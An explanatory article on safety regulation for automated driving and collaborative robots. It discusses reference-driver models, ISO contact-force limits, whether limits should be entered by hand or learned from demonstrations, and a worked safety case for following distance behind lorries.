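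*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles and requires makers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. Its regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as a possible chapter of the updated guidance.

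Regulators have also begun to discuss learned systems specifically. One document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises treats any retrained system as a new version, which the maker must validate and assess again before release. Refitting a reward after adding a day's recordings would count as retraining. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, need their own requirements. Its concerns include how hard it is to explain such a system's decisions and find the cause of an accident.

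A planner's choices are easier to defend when its learned reward is linear, because an investigator can trace them to particular features. The maker still has to explain where the weights came from. Regulation 185 is unlikely to change soon, since final proposals for amending it are not due until January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The competent and careful driver

An older and narrower rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), already expresses the comparison with a skilled driver in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, with a person ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation includes two models of a human driver for deciding which collisions are preventable.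 If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times gravity, or 7.6 m/s². Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower. The gap closes by 11.5 m before the model driver brakes, by 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 m after that. The collision is preventable if the gap was at least 21 m when the driver began to assess the risk. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add a metre to that distance, so a small change in reaction time changes which crashes a manufacturer is held responsible for.

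The second model starts braking gently as the risk grows. Nobody had validated either model against what people do in real emergencies. In simulations of 38 cut-in near-crashes from an American study, one model generally braked later than the real drivers, and the other reacted substantially earlier. If the standard is a model that brakes later than people do, an automated vehicle can pass despite crashes that a person would have avoided, whereas a model that brakes earlier holds the vehicle to a higher standard than people meet.

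Waymo (2026) has published ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD is more detailed than Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, which focused on when an attentive driver would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and it can represent a driver who acts early to avoid trouble.

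*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver observes how large another vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing, but it cannot measure distance or speed directly, and it misses growth below a threshold. It keeps to its current plan until an accumulating measure of surprise is high enough, then makes a new plan. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

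In the model, the driver prefers plans that keep up its speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh control and leave a safe margin, and it strongly dislikes collisions. These preferences work much like a reward, but Schumann and colleagues chose them instead of inferring them. They adjusted the parameters by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested the model, with the same settings, on a car that fails to give way at a junction. They did not rely on learning from recordings, partly because emergencies are scarce in driving data.

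ReD probably describes a human driver better than the models in Regulation 157 do, but Waymo is measuring its own cars with a model it helped write. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can at least check the model.

### A yardstick is not training data

A reference driver sets a minimum standard for outcomes, such as whether the car avoids a collision or how fast it hits, but it would be a poor demonstrator. An automated car that can start braking after 0.3 seconds needs 12.5 m to avoid a collision in the cut-in described above. A car trained to imitate the reference driver would copy its delay of 1.15 seconds and need 21 m. It would pass the legal test but still hit cars that it could have avoided by braking sooner.

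Demonstrations are a poor standard for judging a planner. A planner that matches recorded traffic also matches some tailgating. Even matching instructors shows only that the planner behaves like them in the situations they encountered. As with other scenario tests, a comparison with ReD counts as evidence only in scenarios that the engineer did not use for tuning.

The UN rules leave open which benchmark manufacturers use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed guidance text that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based comparison, or both, but they should explain how they apply the concept. If they use data from a population of drivers, they also have to select and process it appropriately. A company that compares its car with instructors would therefore need to explain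 why those instructors represent careful driving.

### Force and speed limits for robots

The standard for industrial robots is more specific. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, now incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a workspace with people. That specification limits the force of contact with each part of the body. For a hand or a chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps it and 280 newtons in a brief impact. If $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the moving robot, the highest permitted speed is

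$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1} .$$

The specification assumes that a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and that a chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may therefore move at up to 1.36 m/s where it could strike only a hand, but only up to 0.63 m/s where it could strike a chest. Separate pressure limits can require a lower speed if the gripper has a sharp edge.

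Engineers could not have inferred these numbers from demonstrations, since skilled operators don't show how hard a robot may hit someone. The standard also limits the tool's speed to 0.25 m/s when a person teaches a robot from close by in manual mode. This limit can distort the demonstrations, as the speed governor did for the vehicles driven side by side.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A learned limit does not evolve in service if engineers freeze it after training, so a manufacturer might argue that this requirement does not apply, but relying on that argument without asking an assessor would be unwise. The regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep it within its defined task and movement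 space. Engineers should enter this limit by hand too.

### Which limits to enter and which to learn

When a law, standard or measurement already gives a limit, engineers should enter it directly instead of learning it from demonstrations. Examples are speed limits, legal minimum gaps, contact forces and the braking a car achieved on a test track. One reason is that recorded traffic includes rule-breaking. Another is that an assessor can check an entered number against its source in a few minutes, while checking a learned one means examining the data, the assumed reward and the fitting method.

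Demonstrations can supply unwritten limits, such as how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist, but a learned limit should only be able to add to the given ones. For following distance, the planner can use the longer of the learned and given gaps. The engineer should also cap the learned gap, because other drivers tend to cut in when it is very long.

Skilled drivers sometimes break a limit for a good reason, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van. An engineer who finds this in the recordings should check whether the law allows an exception and, if it does, write the exception by hand. The algorithm should not be allowed to loosen the limit just because drivers broke it.

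### A safety case for one following distance

Suppose a company's car drives on dry motorways at up to 60 km/h. The original text of Regulation 157, reproduced by Lexploria, sets a minimum gap that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. The company enters this minimum as a fixed requirement. From recordings of driving instructors, it infers that they stay at least 2.0 seconds (33.3 m at 60 km/h) behind a lorry that blocks their view.

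The main claim is that the car does not create an unreasonable risk by following such lorries too closely. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is long enough | A stopping-distance calculation and brake tests | The car starts braking within 0.5 seconds and reaches 7 m/s² | A longer delay or weaker braking |
| Skilled drivers keep at least this gap | 29 instructors, one staged run each, all at 2.0 seconds or more | Without the limit, at least 10% of such runs would go below 2.0 seconds | Unexplained runs below 2.0 seconds, or another reason for staying back |
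| The car keeps the gap | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with lorries | The car recognises when its view is blocked | The car closes the gap by its own action |
| The gap remains adequate in service | Records of headway and hard braking behind lorries | Any change to the software leads to new tests | More near misses than the company predicted |

The first claim matters most. In the worst case, the lorry hits a hidden queue and stops dead. The car travels 8.3 m before it brakes and another 19.8 m while braking, so it needs 28.2 m to stop. At the legal minimum gap, it would hit the lorry at about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h). At the learned gap, it stops with 5 m to spare.

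The calculation would have justified a gap of 1.7 seconds without any demonstrations. The instructors contributed the idea that a blocked view calls for a different limit, along with some extra margin. No standard gives the assessor a way to judge the second claim, so the company should not let the car's safety depend on it.

The third claim needs an exception for cut-ins. If a lorry moves in 15 m ahead, it makes the gap shorter than the car's limit. Regulation 157 lets the car restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The company can adopt the same rule for the learned limit, and should test it with another vehicle close behind the car.

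For the fourth claim, the company has some evidence that headway is worth monitoring. European Commission research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested safety indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

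New evidence can disprove one claim without affecting the others. If a thirtieth instructor follows a lorry at 1.8 seconds, the company can no longer say that skilled drivers always keep a 2.0-second gap, but the stopping calculation still holds. If a brake test on worn tyres shows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the car needs 36.1 m to stop, and the learned gap is too short however many instructors kept to it. The company would then have to lengthen the gap to at least 2.2 seconds, lower the top speed or replace tyres sooner.
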